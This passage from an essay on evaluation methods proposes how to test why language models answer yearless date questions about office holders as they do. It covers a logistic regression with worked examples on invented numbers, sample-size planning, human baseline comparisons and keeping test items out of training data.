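Researchers could instead ask a model which December the question refers to, but this adds a second task. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experiment that tested models' grammar in two ways. In one, researchers asked models to choose the better of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In the other, they compared the probabilities the models gave each sentence, which often produced better results. A model can favor correct grammar without being good at judging grammar when asked. Similarly, it might use one reading of "December" to answer the question and describe a different one when asked.

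### A statistical model

The predictions can go into one equation, a form of logistic regression:

D = b₀ + b_L × L + b_A × A + b_R × R + (name) + (month)

- L is the strength of the link between the name and the office. Researchers could measure it with document counts like Kang and Choi's.
- A is 1 if the person held the office in at least one such month, and 0 otherwise.
- R is 1 if the person held it in the most recent such month, and 0 otherwise.
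- The last two terms let each name and each month have its own tendency toward "Yes". A general link between March and inaugurations, for example, goes into the month term.

The probability of "Yes", leaving other replies aside, is then 1/(1 + e^(−D)). Each explanation predicts which coefficients will be above zero:

| Explanation | b_L | b_A | b_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between name and office | Positive | 0 | 0 |
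| Any-month reading | 0 | Positive | 0 |
| Most-recent reading | 0 | 0 | Positive |

To test for a missing present anchor, researchers would fit the equation twice, once to prompts without today's date and once to prompts with it. If the missing date is the cause, b_R should be larger in the fit with the date, and b_L or b_A smaller. The Truman and Roosevelt questions need their own comparison, because on most other questions a guessed year gives the same answer as the any-month reading.

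An example with invented numbers shows how b_A works. Hayes was president from 4 March 1877 to 4 March 1881, immediately before Garfield, so A is 1 for him in every month.

| | P("Yes"), August | P("Yes"), October | D, August | D, October | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garfield | 95% | 60% | 2.94 | 0.41 | 2.54 |
| Hayes | 96% | 94% | 3.18 | 2.75 | 0.43 |

Both names have a higher D in August. For Hayes, the difference of 0.43 can come only from the month, since he held the office in both. For Garfield, it also includes the effect of his not being president in October. So

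b_A = 2.54 − 0.43 = 2.11

Having held the office in that month multiplies the odds of "Yes" by e^2.11, or about eight. A link between name and office doesn't predict this. But the any-month reading doesn't explain why the model still outputs "Yes" 60% of the time for Garfield in October. The model may lack reliable information about his dates, or his link to the presidency may make "Yes" more likely. A question about October 1881 would help distinguish these explanations. If the model outputs "No" to that question almost every time, it has the information that he was no longer president.

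### Repeated samples and the number of names

Asking about Garfield 500 times gives a precise estimate for Garfield but says little about other office holders. The unit of analysis should therefore be the name. If s is how much the true D varies between names, e is the error from a single sample, k is the number of names and n is the number of samples for each name, the standard error of the average is roughly

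√(s²/k + e²/(kn))

More samples per name shrink only the second part. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that s is 1.5, e is 2, and the budget is 1,000 samples. The standard error is 1.06 with two names and 500 samples each, but 0.25 with forty names and 25 samples each.

Wording each question in several ways would help, since a result might depend on a phrase such as "serving as president". The wordings should count as variations of one name, not as extra names.

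### Comparing models with people

Betley assumed that people take "December" to mean last December. Claiming that a model's answer is unlike a human one requires measuring how people answer. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns that critics often judge machines against an inflated idea of human ability.

The conditions also need to match. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) distinguishes what a system knows from what it does when tested. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface. Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each.

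Millière and Rathkopf discuss a case in which people outperformed language models on sentences with nested clauses. Only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

The most important difference between people and models on yearless date questions is that people know today's date. One comparison should therefore give the model the date. Another should keep people from relying on it, for instance by telling them that the question comes from an undated sheet of paper. If people then also answer "Yes" about Obama, a model's "Yes" without a date is less strange than it looks. People and models should have the same limit on answer length.

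People may also lack the necessary knowledge. *Remembering the Presidents* reports that students recall the first few presidents, the most recent ones, and Lincoln and his immediate successors better than the rest. In a survey of 326 people described in Washington University in St. Louis' *Americans recognize ‘past presidents’ who never were, study finds*, about 71% identified Hamilton as a past president, and nearly a third identified "Thomas Moore", a common name the researchers included as a decoy. Fewer than 60% recognized Chester Arthur, who took over when Garfield died.

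Henry Roediger, one of the two researchers, thinks that people make these mistakes when a name is familiar in the right context and they can't recall what the person did. This kind of familiarity is close to a surface association, so an answer based on such an association may resemble a human one. Because of these mistakes, a person who says "Yes" about Hamilton in December may simply believe that he was president. The survey should check for this belief after the main question, or use Tolven instead and give everyone her dates.

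Each person should answer only one yearless question, because seeing Garfield in August and then in October would reveal the purpose of the test. For the same reason, a model should get each question in a new conversation. After answering, people can say which December they had in mind. With 200 people per question, the margin of error is at most about 7 percentage points. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting such comparisons.

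### Keeping the questions out of training data

Betley's questions have been on a public forum since September 2025, along with an explanation of what is strange about the answers. A newer model may have learned from that discussion. If it answers "No" about Obama but "Yes" about a comparable president not mentioned there, it may have learned the published example without changing how it handles other questions.

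Researchers should keep most of their names and wordings private until they have finished, and invent new office holders for each round. They should also write down every predicted answer before giving any model the questions. Gardner and colleagues advise against checking a model's answers while writing a contrast set, because the set can then reflect that model's quirks. The items here don't need such checks, because the dates in office determine where the explanations disagree.

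### When different questions have different causes

The answers to the four original questions may have different causes. GPT-4.1 might guess a year for Germany, repeat an association for mammoths and use the any-December reading for Obama. Averaging over the questions could hide these differences. For example, if a model followed the any-month reading for 20 short-term office holders and said "Yes" in every month for another 20, the average b_A would fall between the two groups' values and match neither. Researchers should therefore let b_A differ between names and publish the results for each one.

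Two causes can also affect a single answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that had learned a general method for a type of addition but still made errors, because answers they had memorized earlier interfered with it. Likewise, a model might compare Garfield's term with October while the link between his name and the presidency makes "Yes" more likely. Such a conflict could produce the 60% in the worked example.

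Any result is easy to explain afterwards if each question can have a different cause. To prevent this, researchers could use six of the twelve months to decide which explanation best fits the model's answers about a short-term office holder, then use that explanation to predict the answers for the other six. Each set of six should include months inside and outside the term. If the predictions fail, the explanation chosen for that office holder only described the first six answers.
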